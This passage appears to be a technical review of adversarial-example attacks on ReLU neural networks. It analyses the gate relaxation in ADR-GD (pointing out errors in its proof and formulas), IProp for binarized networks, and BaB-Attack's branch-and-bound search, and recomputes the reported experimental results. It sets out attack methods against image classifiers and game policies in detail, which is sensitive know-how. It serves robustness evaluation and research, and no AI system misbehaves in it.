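### The penalty for mismatched gates

A gate disagrees with the real network if η is below 1/2 while the neuron is on, or above 1/2 while it is off. For such a neuron the penalty is

Lⱼ = (|gⱼ| / ‖pⱼ‖) · |ηⱼ − 1/2|,

and for all other neurons it is zero. Here gⱼ is the pre-activation in the real network. The vector pⱼ is the neuron's row in the matrix

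W⁽ˡ⁾ diag(sig(η⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)) W⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ ⋯ diag(sig(η⁽¹⁾)) W⁽¹⁾,

so it is the normal to the neuron's boundary in the input space, calculated with the gates instead of the real on/off states. If the gates in the earlier layers match the real network, |gⱼ| / ‖pⱼ‖ is the Euclidean distance from the input to that boundary, treated as a flat plane. The penalty is this distance times the amount by which the gate is on the wrong side of 1/2.

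Without the division by ‖pⱼ‖, neurons in deep layers could dominate the sum because their pre-activations can be much larger. In a random network with 500 neurons per layer and weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, like some of those Yu and Gao tested, a typical pre-activation grows about ninefold from one hidden layer to the next. Two layers deeper, the unnormalised penalty for the same distance would be about 80 times as large.

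The complete function that ADR-GD minimises is

L*(x, η) = −J(x, η) + β Σⱼ Lⱼ,

where J(x, η) is the objective calculated by the gated network and β is the weight of the penalty.

### Updating the input

Each iteration updates the input first, then the gates, and finally β. The input update combines the gradient of the gated objective with a penalty term. The gated gradient equals the ordinary input gradient when all gates match the real pattern. For each mismatched gate, the penalty moves the input straight towards that neuron's boundary until the input crosses it and the real neuron takes the gate's state.

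Suppose that the gate of c is at η = 1 in the one-input network, with the input at 0 and β = 2. The gated objective moves the input left with strength 0.8, and the penalty moves it left with strength 2 × (1 − 1/2) = 1. Both move it in the same direction because c has a positive downstream slope, so the gated objective rises as the input approaches the boundary of c. Once the input has passed −0.4, the penalty is zero, and the gradient moves the input the rest of the way to the adversarial region.

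Yu and Gao's printed formula for this update omits the factor |ηⱼ − 1/2|, although differentiating L* produces it. The omission doubles the pull on a gate at η = 1, but multiplies it by 250 on a gate at η = 0.504, from 0.008 to 2.

The published algorithm doesn't project the input back into the allowed neighbourhood, so an attack with a perturbation budget needs an added projection step, as in PGD. For large networks, Yu and Gao use gates in only some layers and leave the other ReLUs unchanged.

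### Updating the gates and the penalty weight

The objective and the penalty also act on the gates. The penalty pushes a mismatched gate back towards 1/2 with strength β|gⱼ| / ‖pⱼ‖, so it pushes harder the further the input is from the neuron's boundary. The printed formula for this derivative has the same sign for both kinds of mismatch, so it must be wrong for one of them. The objective is supposed to push gates in the direction given by the flip rule.

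If it does, the steep sigmoid makes the penalty weak. In the one-input network at x = 0, the opening force on the gate of c would be 2000 sig(η)(1 − sig(η)), and the closing force, with β = 2, would be 0.8. With small enough steps, η would settle at about 0.504, where the forces balance and the gate is still 99.96% open. For the extra neuron with its boundary at x = 5, the closing force is 10, but the opening force is ten times as large as for c, so η again settles at about 0.504. The penalty would therefore not close the gate of a neuron that no allowed input can switch on.

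ADR-GD adds random noise to a layer's gates when the gradient on them is small, at most once every five iterations in the image attacks. A small gradient is no more reliable as a sign of a saddle point for the gates than it is for the input. With a steep sigmoid, the gradient on matching gates is close to zero unless some of them are very near 1/2, whether or not a saddle point is nearby.

The noise does move gates that have no gradient, but slowly. In the untargeted MNIST attacks, the noise scale is 0.1 and the step size for the gates is 0.25, so one noisy update changes a gate by about 0.025 if the noise is standard normal. At most about 50 of the 250 iterations include noise, and together they typically move a gate by less than 0.2. A gate that starts at 0 or 1 would rarely reach 1/2 from noise alone.

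The penalty weight β rises in proportion to the total penalty when that total is above a tolerance, and falls by a fixed amount when it is below. This lets mismatches persist for a while but penalizes them more and more heavily. β starts at 2 for the MNIST attacks and at 0.5 for the untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10. The printed algorithm does not prevent β from falling below zero, where the penalty would reward mismatches.

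### Does the gradient follow the flip rule?

ADR-GD follows the gradient of L* on the gates instead of applying the flip rule directly. Yu and Gao justify this with their Proposition 5.4, which states that this gradient gives descent directions of the original function if the gates match the real pattern. In the proof, they try to show that the gradient never has a negative inner product with the direction of the flip rule.

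We can test this claim on the one-input network at x = 0, maximising −f. By the chain rule, the derivative of J with respect to ηⱼ is the product of the downstream slope, the pre-activation and the derivative of the sigmoid. The last factor is always positive, so the derivative of J has the same sign as the product of the other two.

| Neuron | State at x = 0 | Pre-activation | Downstream slope for −f | Flip rule | Slope × pre-activation |
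|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | on | 1 | 0.2 | stay on | +0.20 |
| b | off | −0.5 | −0.6 | stay off | +0.30 |
| c | off | −0.4 | 1 | switch on | −0.40 |

For both neurons that are off, the gradient gives the opposite result to the flip rule. It opens the gate of b, which should stay closed, and keeps the gate of c closed when it should open. The flip rule changes only c, so the inner product is −0.40 times a positive number, and the proposition is therefore false.

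The same thing happens in any ReLU network. A neuron that is on has a positive pre-activation, so the gradient and the flip rule give the same answer about whether to switch it off. A neuron that is off has a negative pre-activation, which reverses the sign, so they give opposite answers about whether to switch it on. The proposition therefore fails for exactly the off neurons, which an ordinary gradient leaves out and which the gates were introduced to handle.

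The proof's formula for the gradient on a gate mistakenly divides by the neuron's pre-activation. The flip rule includes this division, but the chain rule does not produce it. If the gradient did include it, the signs would agree.

The true gradient compares affine functions at the current input. Opening a gate without moving x replaces the current region's function with the one on the other side of the neuron's boundary. At x = 0, the margin is 0.3 in the middle region, while the left region's function would give 0.7 and the right region's function 0. The right region looks best, although no input in it has a margin below 0.2. Its function is low at x = 0 because the kink at 0.5 is convex, so the line on the far side of the kink passes below the real margin when extended back. Yu and Gao's illustration of the method, like the chain rule but unlike the flip rule, selects the pattern whose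 affine function has the highest objective at the current input.

The input can still move the right way when the wrong gate is open. With the gates of a and b open, the slope of the gated −f is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so the gated objective moves the input left, away from the trap. The penalty pulls it right, towards the boundary of b. If the gate of b is at η = 1 and β = 2, the pull has strength 1 and the input goes right, but if the gate is at 0.504, the pull has strength 0.008 and the input goes left, towards the adversarial inputs. The chain-rule version may therefore escape some traps by moving away from the neurons that create them, a different mechanism from the paper's.

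Without neuron b, this accidental help disappears. The margin becomes 0.5 − 0.2 ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x − 0.4), which is −0.1 at x = −1 and 0.1 at x = 1. Starting from x = 0, the chain-rule gradient keeps the gate of c closed, so unless noise opens it, the attack follows the same path as PGD to x = 1 and fails. The flip rule opens the gate of c, and the input moves left until it becomes adversarial.

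This check covers only the published mathematics, so it doesn't establish how the experiments worked. The printed algorithm updates the gates with the gradient of L*, which contains no division by the pre-activation, but the program may include the division, as the proof does. Yu and Gao have released their code, but until someone checks it to see which version they ran, we can't attribute ADR-GD's measured success to the flip rule or its failures to the chain rule.

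### No bound and no guarantee

Unlike the linear relaxation, ADR-GD cannot prove that an input is safe, because the gated margin can be higher or lower than the real margin. At x = 0 in the one-input network, the real margin is 0.3, but the gated margin is 0.7 with the pattern (1, 0, 1) and 0 with the pattern (1, 1, 0).

Minimising the gated margin over all inputs and gates without the penalty would give a valid but loose lower bound. In the one-input network, the minimum is −1, at x = −1 with the gates of b and c open, whereas the linear relaxation gave the exact answer, −0.1. The bound would also be hard to compute in a larger network, because the gated margin multiplies gates by pre-activations and so is not convex. Gradient steps may end at a local minimum of L* that depends on the starting values, the step sizes and β. Yu and Gao leave the analysis of convergence to future work.

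As with the linear relaxation, only the real margin shows whether the attack has succeeded. The printed algorithm returns the last input it reaches, which may not be the best one, so it makes sense to evaluate the real margin after every update.

Following the flip rule exactly wouldn't provide a guarantee either, because it sets each gate separately and can select a pattern that no input produces. This happens with the earlier margin f(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) on the interval from −1 to 1 when the search starts from x = 0.1. Both neurons have a downstream slope of 1 for −f, so the rule opens both gates. The gated objective is then −0.5 + x − x = −0.5, which is constant, so only the penalty moves the input. On either side of zero, the penalty pulls the input towards the boundary of the neuron that is off. Both boundaries are at x = 0, so the input ends up near there, where the margin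 is highest.

PGD from the same starting point goes right and reaches the adversarial input at x = 1. The chain-rule version of ADR-GD would do the same, because the gradient keeps the second neuron's gate closed. So the chain rule and the flip rule each succeed on some networks where the other fails, and on this network the flip rule does worse than PGD, which has no gates.

### Setting targets for hidden layers

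An attack can work backwards from the output, solving an exact problem at each layer, to avoid activation patterns that no input produces. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina, 2018) applies this approach to networks whose weights are all −1 or 1 and whose hidden neurons output only the sign of their pre-activation. The output of such a network changes only where a hidden neuron flips, so its true input gradient is zero wherever it exists.

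Gradient attacks on binarized networks must use a substitute derivative. A common one sets the slope of the sign function to 1 for pre-activations between −1 and 1 and to 0 elsewhere. Khalil and colleagues varied one input of a small network with three hidden layers of 30 neurons and compared the real outputs with those of the approximation implied by this derivative. The two behaved very differently, so the substitute gradient may point in the wrong direction.

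Their attack, IProp, first chooses an ideal target for the last hidden layer. The attacker wants to raise the score of a target class relative to the currently predicted class, so a neuron should output 1 if its weight to the target class is larger than its weight to the predicted class, and −1 if it is smaller. The flip rule uses the same idea, but here it is exact for the last layer because flipping a sign neuron changes the difference between the scores by a fixed amount, twice the difference between the two weights. A ReLU that switches on starts with an output of zero, so its effect depends on how far the input then moves past the boundary.

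IProp passes the target back one layer at a time. For each layer, it solves a small mixed-integer program to find the on/off pattern that produces as much of the next layer's target as possible. This pattern becomes the target for the layer before. At the first hidden layer, IProp solves a final program to find a perturbation within the budget that achieves as many of that layer's targets as possible.

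These small programs are still NP-hard, but Khalil and colleagues' solver took only a few seconds for each in networks with two to five hidden layers and 100 to 500 neurons. A single program for the whole network soon became too hard to solve as the network or the budget grew.

When the problem is split, the perturbation budget appears only in the final program, so the earlier programs may produce targets that no allowed perturbation can reach. A layer may also have several patterns that match the next layer's target equally well, and some may be easier to reach than others.

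To limit this problem, IProp takes small steps. It keeps the neurons in the last hidden layer that already match the ideal target and adds a random sample of those that do not. After solving the programs for this reduced target, it runs the perturbed image through the real network. It keeps the new perturbation only if the difference between the two scores has improved, and then tries another sample. This safeguard, which ADR-GD lacks, prevents the best perturbation found so far from getting worse, even if a target is impossible to reach.

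Khalil and colleagues report that IProp compares favourably with an iterated version of FGSM on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. This is limited evidence for searching over activation patterns in ReLU networks, because FGSM had to use the substitute derivative, and part of IProp's advantage may come from that derivative giving a misleading gradient. A ReLU network has an exact gradient almost everywhere, so an attack on its activation pattern has to beat PGD, which can use that gradient.

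## What the sigmoid relaxation achieved in experiments

Yu and Gao compared ADR-GD with FGSM and PGD on image classifiers. ADR-GD did about as well as PGD on networks with ordinary training and much better on adversarially trained ones. It is unclear how much of that advantage comes from the gates, because the PGD baseline looks weak. In separate tests on random networks, ADR-GD beat gradient ascent by 4–8%. On the larger networks, most of this gain disappeared without the random noise on the gates.

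### Attacks on image classifiers

On MNIST, Yu and Gao attacked small convolutional networks with a budget of 0.2. On CIFAR-10, they attacked VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, with a budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, they attacked a pretrained Wide ResNet-50-2, a 50-layer residual network with extra-wide layers, with a budget of 2/255. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they also attacked networks trained on FGSM or PGD examples. ADR-GD ran for 250 iterations on MNIST and 500 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while PGD ran until it converged.

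On the larger networks, ADR-GD searched over only a small part of the activation pattern and used the ordinary gradient for the remaining ReLUs. Yu and Gao gave gates only to the last layer of the ImageNet network. Their count of variables implies 200,704 gates, which is exactly the number of ReLUs in the final residual block and less than 2% of the ReLUs in the network. The count for CIFAR-10 implies 20,480 gates, about 7% of the ReLUs in a standard VGG19.

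Adversarial training cut PGD's success rate on MNIST from 96.78% to 4.92%, but ADR-GD still succeeded on 27.93% of images against the adversarially trained network. Yu and Gao report that ADR-GD had a higher success rate than both baselines in every case, though they give the other rates only in a figure.

The MNIST rates mean that PGD missed at least 82% of the images that ADR-GD broke. That is far more than in Tjeng and colleagues' exact counts, where PGD with a single start missed 18% of the vulnerable images at the same budget and 43% at twice the budget. Their networks were trained differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the difference suggests either that Yu and Gao's network masks its gradients or that their PGD was poorly configured. Yu and Gao list nine settings for ADR-GD, chosen separately for each dataset and type of attack, but no step size or number of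 restarts for PGD.

They also did not run AutoAttack or PGD on the margin, or compare against Zhang and colleagues' branch-and-bound attack, which they cite. They did not compute a verified bound either, so it is unknown how many of the 72% of MNIST images that survived ADR-GD have adversarial examples.

The two attacks also differ in how they use the gradient, which is unrelated to the gates. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, whereas ADR-GD rescales the gradient and keeps the relative sizes of its entries. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) reports that a method using raw gradients beats PGD with no extra computation. That method keeps a second, unclipped copy of the perturbation, which can exceed the budget. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* also widens the budget temporarily, and reports a higher success rate than AutoAttack on 105 robust models. Neither change requires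 separate variables for the activation pattern. Running ADR-GD with its gates fixed to the real pattern would have shown how much of its lead on images came from the gates.

### The cost of an iteration

Each ADR-GD iteration takes much longer than a PGD step because it also updates the gates and computes the penalty. We calculated the last two columns of this table from the running times that Yu and Gao report.

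| Dataset | One PGD step | One ADR-GD iteration | Ratio | PGD steps in the time of a full ADR-GD run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.000622 s | 0.0108 s | 17 | 4,300 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00107 s | 0.0136 s | 13 | 6,400 |
| ImageNet | 0.00658 s | 0.0417 s | 6 | 3,200 |

The ratio is lowest on ImageNet, probably because so few of that network's neurons have gates. Gates in every layer would cost more.

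More steps would not have helped a PGD run that had already converged, but the extra time would have allowed restarts. On MNIST, 43 PGD runs of 100 steps take about as long as one ADR-GD run. If each random start has a 5% chance of leading to an adversarial example, 43 independent starts have an 89% chance of finding at least one. That chance falls to 35% if each start has a 1% chance of success, and to 4% if each has a 0.1% chance.

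Results on other networks suggest that these probabilities can be very low. Restarts barely lowered robust accuracy in Doldo and colleagues' experiments, and 100,000 starts all failed on Wang and colleagues' two MNIST images. Restarts alone might therefore not have closed the 23-percentage-point gap on MNIST. A different loss, step size or target class might have done more, and would have been easy to try.

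### What individual images show

Yu and Gao print the losses for a few example images. They presumably chose these images to illustrate the method, so the losses do not show how often each attack fails, but they offer some clues about why it fails.

| True class | Loss before attack | FGSM | PGD | ADR-GD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | 0.003 | 0.011 | 0.021 | 22.030 |
| Digit 4 | 0.000 | 7.430 | 32.246 | 64.006 |
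| Horse | 0.495 | 1.993 | 2.840 | 3.014 |
| Ship | 1.008 | 3.659 | 3.422 | 4.776 |
| Automobile | 0.000 | 0.022 | 0.188 | 0.842 |

The two methods differed most strikingly on the digit 1. PGD barely raised the loss and the network still recognised the digit, while ADR-GD found an image that the network labelled 5. Rounding did not wipe out PGD's gradient, even though the loss was close to zero. A loss of 0.003 means that the network gives the true class a probability of 99.7%, which reduces the gradient to about 0.3% of its unsaturated size, still far too large for 32-bit arithmetic to round to zero. The reduction also doesn't affect PGD's step, which depends only on the gradient's sign. On the digit 4, PGD raised the loss from 0.000 to 32.246, so a tiny initial loss does not always stop it.

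PGD may have failed on the digit 1 because it got stuck at a kink, or because the loss steered it towards the wrong rival class. Cross-entropy gives more weight to rivals that already have higher probability, so PGD may have worked on raising the score of some digit other than 5. Running PGD on the margin against 5 would help separate these explanations. If it succeeded, the choice of rival would be the likely cause, but if it failed from many starts, a kink or gradient masking would be more plausible.

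The result on the ship is another reason to doubt the baseline. FGSM and PGD both fooled the network, but FGSM reached a higher loss. A PGD attack that tried one full-budget step first and kept the best point it found would have done at least as well as FGSM.

### Attacks on game-playing policies

Yu and Gao also attacked video game policies, which are networks that choose the next move from the image on the screen. The attacker changes each image slightly so that the policy makes a worse move. In two games, FruitBot and CoinRun, PGD sharply reduced the average reward, and ADR-GD reduced it further. In CoinRun, ADR-GD with a budget of 3/255 reduced the reward as much as PGD did with 5/255. Reward measures an attack's strength only indirectly, because some wrong moves don't lower it, so these results don't show how many adversarial examples PGD missed.

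### Random networks

Yu and Gao tested the parts of ADR-GD separately on a simpler problem. They drew each network's weights uniformly between −1 and 1 and searched for the input in [−1, 1]ⁿ that gives the highest output. Model A has 10 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Model B has 10 inputs and three hidden layers of 500 neurons, and Model C has the same hidden layers as B but 128 inputs.

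ADR-GD reached higher average outputs than gradient ascent on all three models, by 8.3% on Model A, 4.5% on Model B and 5.2% on Model C. The experiments also included three other baselines, and the gains over the best baseline for each model were 5%, 3% and 3%. Yu and Gao report averages without their spread, and they gave each method a fixed number of iterations rather than equal time. Random networks are unusually easy for gradient methods, so these gains are weak evidence of how ADR-GD would perform on adversarially trained classifiers.

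Each ablation removes one part of the method. We calculated the percentages in brackets, which give the share of ADR-GD's gain over gradient ascent that each removal eliminates.

| Version | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 40.58 | 3873.76 | 35807.10 |
| Full ADR-GD | 43.95 | 4047.99 | 37672.04 |
| Objective does not update the gates | 43.33 (18%) | 3914.25 (77%) | 36609.58 (57%) |
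| Penalty does not update the input | 43.74 (6%) | 3940.10 (62%) | 36822.27 (46%) |
| No normalisation | 43.90 (1%) | 3995.62 (30%) | 36064.52 (86%) |
| No noise on the gates | 43.13 (24%) | 3882.18 (95%) | 36036.73 (88%) |

Removing the noise did the most harm on every model. On B and C, ADR-GD without noise did worse than the best baseline. This is probably because noise can move a gate close to 1/2, where the sigmoid is steep enough for the objective to affect it, or push it past 1/2 directly.

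Yu and Gao used much more noise in these tests than in the MNIST attacks. If the noise is standard normal, one noisy update moves a gate by about 0.1 on Model A, 0.2 on B and 0.44 on C. Each run of 3,000 iterations allows up to 120 such updates. On Model C, a single noisy update would flip about one in eight gates that start at 0 or 1. In the untargeted attacks, one noisy update moves a gate by about 0.1 on CIFAR-10, with up to 100 such updates, but by only 0.025 on MNIST. Noise can therefore explain much of the gain on random networks and may have helped on CIFAR-10, but it is less likely to explain the 27.93% on MNIST.

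Removing the objective's gradient on the gates reduced the gain only slightly on Model A but eliminated most of it on Model B. Results got worse on all three models, so the gradient was useful in these tests. Its sign is still in doubt, because the sign given by the chain rule contradicts the flip rule for every neuron that is off. The ablation doesn't show which sign the program used, since the chain-rule version can also escape some traps.

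Normalisation made almost no difference on Model A. Yu and Gao attribute this to neuron sizes varying less from layer to layer in small networks. That does not explain the difference between B and C, whose hidden layers have the same widths and so grow at about the same rate. The two tests also used different noise scales, and the penalty weight β grew 50 times more slowly on C, either of which may have contributed.

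### The steepness of the sigmoid

Yu and Gao repeated the tests on Models A and C with different values of the steepness α.

| Method | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 40.58 | 35807.10 |
| ADR-GD, α = 20 | 25.84 | 19942.94 |
| ADR-GD, α = 200 | 43.75 | 36219.05 |
| ADR-GD, α = 2,000 | 43.95 | 37672.04 |
| ADR-GD, α = 20,000 | 44.12 | 37054.31 |

With α = 20, the average output fell to 36% below gradient ascent on Model A and 44% below it on Model C. This must have happened because many gates started near 1/2 or moved close to it during the search, which made the gated network inaccurate. Gates at 0 or 1 would have kept it accurate, since even at this steepness they let through the correct amount to within 0.005% of the pre-activation. With a steeper sigmoid, most of the gates near 1/2 are effectively fully on or fully off, so the gated network stays close to one with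 a definite activation pattern.

Increasing the steepness further affected the results on Model C but not on Model A. On C, α = 200 achieved 22% of the gain from α = 2,000, and α = 20,000 achieved 67%. Model C has one more hidden layer in which errors from half-open gates can multiply, which may explain the poor result at α = 200. These errors are rarer at α = 20,000, but the objective can move a gate only if its value is within about 0.001 of 1/2.

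## Branch and bound over activation patterns

Branch and bound avoids the inaccuracy that half-open gates cause in the gated network. It fixes some neurons fully on or off and relaxes the rest in a way that still gives a valid lower bound on the margin. General-purpose MIP solvers work the same way but are slow on neural networks. BaB-Attack, by Zhang and colleagues, replaces most of the solver's work with bounds that a GPU can compute for thousands of partial activation patterns at once. It also uses near misses from gradient attacks to decide which neurons to fix.

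### A search tree for the one-input network

In the one-input network with a budget of 1, neuron a is always on, so only b and c can switch. The search starts at the root of a tree, where neither is fixed. The triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.1 there. An adversarial example may therefore exist, so the search splits on one neuron, such as c.

With c off, the input must be at least −0.4, and the lowest relaxed margin is 0.2, at x = 0.5. This is positive, so the search discards this half, including the point where PGD gets stuck. With c on, the input must be at most −0.4, and the lowest relaxed margin is −0.1, at x = −1. The real margin there is also −0.1, so the search has found an adversarial example.

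In a larger network, each node of the tree fixes some neurons and leaves the others free. A leaf fixes all N neurons that can switch, so it allows inputs from at most one linear region and its bound is exact. The tree has 2ᴺ leaves, so the method is practical only if it can discard most of them in large groups.

### Bounds from a backward pass

Solving a linear program at every node would be slow. Bound propagation is much faster, though its bound is slightly weaker. It works backwards from the margin and replaces each ReLU that can switch with a single straight line. If the neuron's output has a negative coefficient, the line is the upper edge of the triangle. If the coefficient is positive, the line is αg, where g is the pre-activation and α is any number from 0 to 1, so the line never lies above the ReLU.

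After the last replacement, a linear function w·x + c lies below the margin everywhere in the allowed neighbourhood. For an ℓ∞ budget, its minimum is

w·x₀ + c − ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of w. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) derives a bound of this kind from the dual of the relaxed linear program and computes it with one modified backward pass through the network. A GPU can run many such passes in parallel.

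The choice of α matters. With c off in the one-input network, the linear function is

0.3 − 0.2x + 0.6α(x − 0.5).

The function's minimum over [−1, 1] is −0.4 for α = 1 and 0.1 for α = 0. For α = 1/3 the function equals 0.2 everywhere, which is the exact minimum of the margin in this half. The verifier α-CROWN searches for good values of α by gradient ascent.

The formula minimises over the whole neighbourhood, although fixing a neuron also restricts the input. Suppose the search splits on b first. With b on, the linear function is 0.7x − 0.3, whose minimum is −1 at x = −1, where b is off. β-CROWN accounts for the restriction by subtracting β(x − 0.5) for some β ≥ 0. This term is never negative while b is on, so the result is still a valid lower bound. With β = 0.7, the function becomes 0.05 everywhere, so the search can discard this half too.

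BaB-Attack uses α,β-CROWN, which combines both techniques, and runs 100 steps of optimisation on the α and β values to tighten the bounds.

### Why a verifier searches in the wrong order

A verifier has to prove that every part of the tree is safe, so it usually splits the part with the lowest bound next. Fixing a neuron tends to raise the bound, so the verifier returns to parts it has split less often, and the tree grows wide and stays shallow. For example, a first split might give bounds of −2 and −1.9. If splitting the part at −2 gives −1.6 and −1.4, the verifier splits the part at −1.9 next.

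This suits a proof, which can discard large groups of patterns without reaching a leaf. An attack needs only one adversarial input, so it can skip most of the tree if it searches deep in the right branch. Near the root, many neurons are still relaxed, so the input with the lowest relaxed margin is often not adversarial in the real network.

Verifiers can still find adversarial examples during the search. The verifier in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) runs the real network on the inputs that attain its lower bounds. In the one-input network, this would find x = −1 before any split.

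### Beam search

BaB-Attack goes deep quickly by keeping only a limited number of parts at each stage, a strategy known as beam search. It first fixes D neurons in all 2ᴰ combinations and computes a lower bound LBᵢ for each resulting part. It then samples K parts without replacement, using the probabilities

pᵢ = exp(−T · LBᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−T · LBⱼ),

where the sum runs over the parts with negative bounds. Parts with positive bounds have probability zero. The attack splits each of the K chosen parts on another D neurons, computes K · 2ᴰ new bounds, and samples again. In the experiments D is 8, so every round splits each chosen part into 256, and K is as large as GPU memory allows.

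The search favors parts with lower bounds, but only weakly. Zhang and colleagues call T a temperature and set it to 0.1. A temperature normally divides the exponent, so a small value concentrates the choice on the best candidates. Here T multiplies the exponent, so a small value spreads the choice more evenly. A part with a bound of −5 is only about 1.6 times as likely to be chosen as one with a bound of −0.1. If the program follows the printed formula, the bounds guide the search mainly by ruling out parts that are provably safe.

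A weak preference may not be a disadvantage, since a very negative bound can also mean that the relaxation is loose. But the search doesn't return to parts it fails to sample, so it can miss an adversarial example and can't prove that none exists. Backtracking would make the search complete, but Zhang and colleagues consider the time and memory required impractical.

Even at eight neurons per round, reaching a leaf takes many rounds. Model B, one of the tested MNIST networks, appears to have 4,804 ReLUs, as many as each of the four networks for which Tjeng and colleagues computed exact error rates. If all of model B's ReLUs could switch, beam search would need about 600 rounds of a few seconds each. BaB-Attack therefore stops early on promising parts of the search tree and gives them to a MIP solver as smaller problems, with the neurons chosen so far fixed.

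### Diving and neighbourhood search

The attack also keeps a pool of near misses, which are allowed inputs whose margin is positive but small. The first ones come from PGD with output-diversified starts, and later ones come from the verifier and the small MIPs. The pool keeps the inputs with the lowest margins, as long as their activation patterns differ.

For each neuron, let q be the share of inputs in the pool for which it is on. The inputs agree on the neuron to the extent that max(q, 1 − q) is close to 1. BaB-Attack uses this agreement in two ways:

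- Diving fixes a neuron in its majority state if max(q, 1 − q) is at least a threshold C. It adds these constraints to the small MIPs from the beam search.
- Neighbourhood search starts from the activation pattern of one near miss and frees every neuron for which min(q, 1 − q) is at least a second threshold. All other neurons stay fixed, and a MIP solver looks for the best setting of the free ones.

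A GPU runs the beam search while CPU cores run the neighbourhood search, and both add their results to the pool.

The experiments set C to 1, so diving fixes only neurons on which the whole pool agrees. They set the second threshold to 0, which every neuron meets, so neighbourhood search as literally stated would free all the neurons and solve the original problem. The intended rule is presumably to free a neuron if at least one input in the pool disagrees.

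With that rule, diving and neighbourhood search fix the same neurons in the same states. The near miss that neighbourhood search starts from doesn't matter, because all of them share the fixed part of the pattern. Each MIP that uses diving also has the constraints from beam search, so it covers only part of what neighbourhood search covers with the same pool. Diving can then help only by making the MIP small enough to solve in time.

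Both techniques assume that adversarial examples have much the same pattern as the near misses. This is false for the one-input network if all the near misses come from the trap. Suppose PGD, with a step of 0.03, alternated between x = 0.48 and x = 0.51, and the pool contains both inputs. Unit b is on for one input and off for the other, while c is off for both. Neighbourhood search frees b, keeps c off, and finds nothing lower than 0.2. Beam search correctly keeps the half with c on, but diving then adds the constraint that c is off. The resulting MIP has no solution, although the MIP without diving would return the adversarial input at −1.

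### Results on hard instances

Zhang and colleagues tested eight networks, two on MNIST and six on CIFAR-10, using all 10,000 test images of each dataset. They first ran AutoAttack and two multi-targeted PGD attacks. Each PGD attack used 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, and one used output-diversified starts. They then tried to prove the remaining correctly classified images safe with α,β-CROWN. The images still undecided are the hard instances.

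This left almost no hard instances for two CIFAR-10 networks, G and H, which had both been trained with a linear-programming bound. For model G, the attacks on the input broke 1,071 of the 6,086 correctly classified images and the verifier proved all the others safe, so the attacks had missed no vulnerable images. Model H had one hard instance.

On the other six networks, BaB-Attack and a MIP solver each had eight CPU cores and up to an hour per image, and BaB-Attack also had a GPU. The solver started from tight α-CROWN bounds on the pre-activations, which made it much stronger than Tjeng and colleagues' original version. The average times in the table exclude runs that timed out.

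| Network | Budget ε | Hard instances | Broken by MIP solver | Average time | Broken by BaB-Attack | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (MNIST) | 0.3 | 47 | 20 | 66 s | 20 | 36 s |
| B (MNIST) | 0.3 | 616 | 20 | 2,210 s | 32 | 167 s |
| C (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 151 | 3 | 989 s | 3 | 55 s |
| D (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 265 | 1 | 867 s | 1 | 96 s |
| E (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 914 | 3 | 1,852 s | 6 | 108 s |
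| F (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 1,207 | 9 | 938 s | 26 | 66 s |

BaB-Attack broke 88 of the 3,200 hard instances, or 2.8%, compared with 56 for the MIP solver. It broke at least as many images as the solver on every network. Its average time was 9 to 18 times shorter than the solver's on models B to F, and a little over half the solver's on the small model A, where startup time accounts for much of the total. For B, E and F, the two methods' averages cover different numbers of images, so those ratios are only approximate.

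The times also exclude unsuccessful attempts. If each of these ran for its full hour, the search would spend about 130 days on one machine on the 3,112 images for which it found no adversarial example, or roughly 35 hours for each image where it succeeded.

Zhang and colleagues also ran six other attacks on the hard instances. Square Attack, with 7,000 queries and 20 restarts, found adversarial examples for four images on model A and three on model B. A more compute-intensive version of AutoAttack succeeded on two images on A, and an attack that models a distribution of adversarial inputs succeeded on one on B and one on F. FAB and two variants of iterated FGSM found none.

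None of these attacks took more than 12 seconds per image, so the comparison doesn't show what they could do in an hour. Square Attack succeeded seven times without using gradients or searching over activation patterns, so a simple random search can find at least some of the adversarial examples that PGD missed.

### The effect on measured robustness

Each dataset has 10,000 test images, so breaking 32 of them lowers the measured robust accuracy by 0.32 percentage points, the largest change on any network. We calculated the figures below from the counts of verified, broken and hard images.

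| Network | Proved safe | Unbroken before BaB-Attack | Unbroken after BaB-Attack | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81.71% | 82.18% | 81.98% | 0.27% |
| B | 67.46% | 73.62% | 73.30% | 5.84% |
| C | 47.48% | 48.99% | 48.96% | 1.48% |
| D | 49.65% | 52.30% | 52.29% | 2.64% |
| E | 44.35% | 53.49% | 53.43% | 9.08% |
| F | 9.00% | 21.07% | 20.81% | 11.81% |

The last column counts images that neither α,β-CROWN nor BaB-Attack settled. The MIP solver may have proved some of them safe, but the paper doesn't report how many. On model A, the solver found adversarial examples for the same number of images as BaB-Attack, as expected if few or none of the other 27 images had one.

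On model B, repeated restarts, separate attacks on each rival class, and AutoAttack together found adversarial examples for 2,271 images. BaB-Attack then found them for 32 more, so the earlier attacks had missed 1.4% of the images now known to be vulnerable. By comparison, PGD with a single start missed between 11% and 43% of vulnerable images in Tjeng and colleagues' exact counts. The true share missed on model B could be as high as 21%, because 584 images remain undecided and all of them might have adversarial examples.

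The main text describes all six networks as adversarially trained, but the appendix lists ordinary training for model F. The verifier proved only 900 of model F's images safe, so most of its 1,207 hard instances may be hard because the bounds are loose, not because the network is difficult to attack. Model F still accounts for 26 of the 88 successes, so adversarial examples that evade strong PGD also occur in networks without adversarial training.

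BaB-Attack also lowered the margin on many images it failed to break, often below the lowest value the other attacks had reached. In those cases the other attacks had not found the minimum, but BaB-Attack had not found an adversarial example either, because the margin was still positive.

### Which parts of the attack matter

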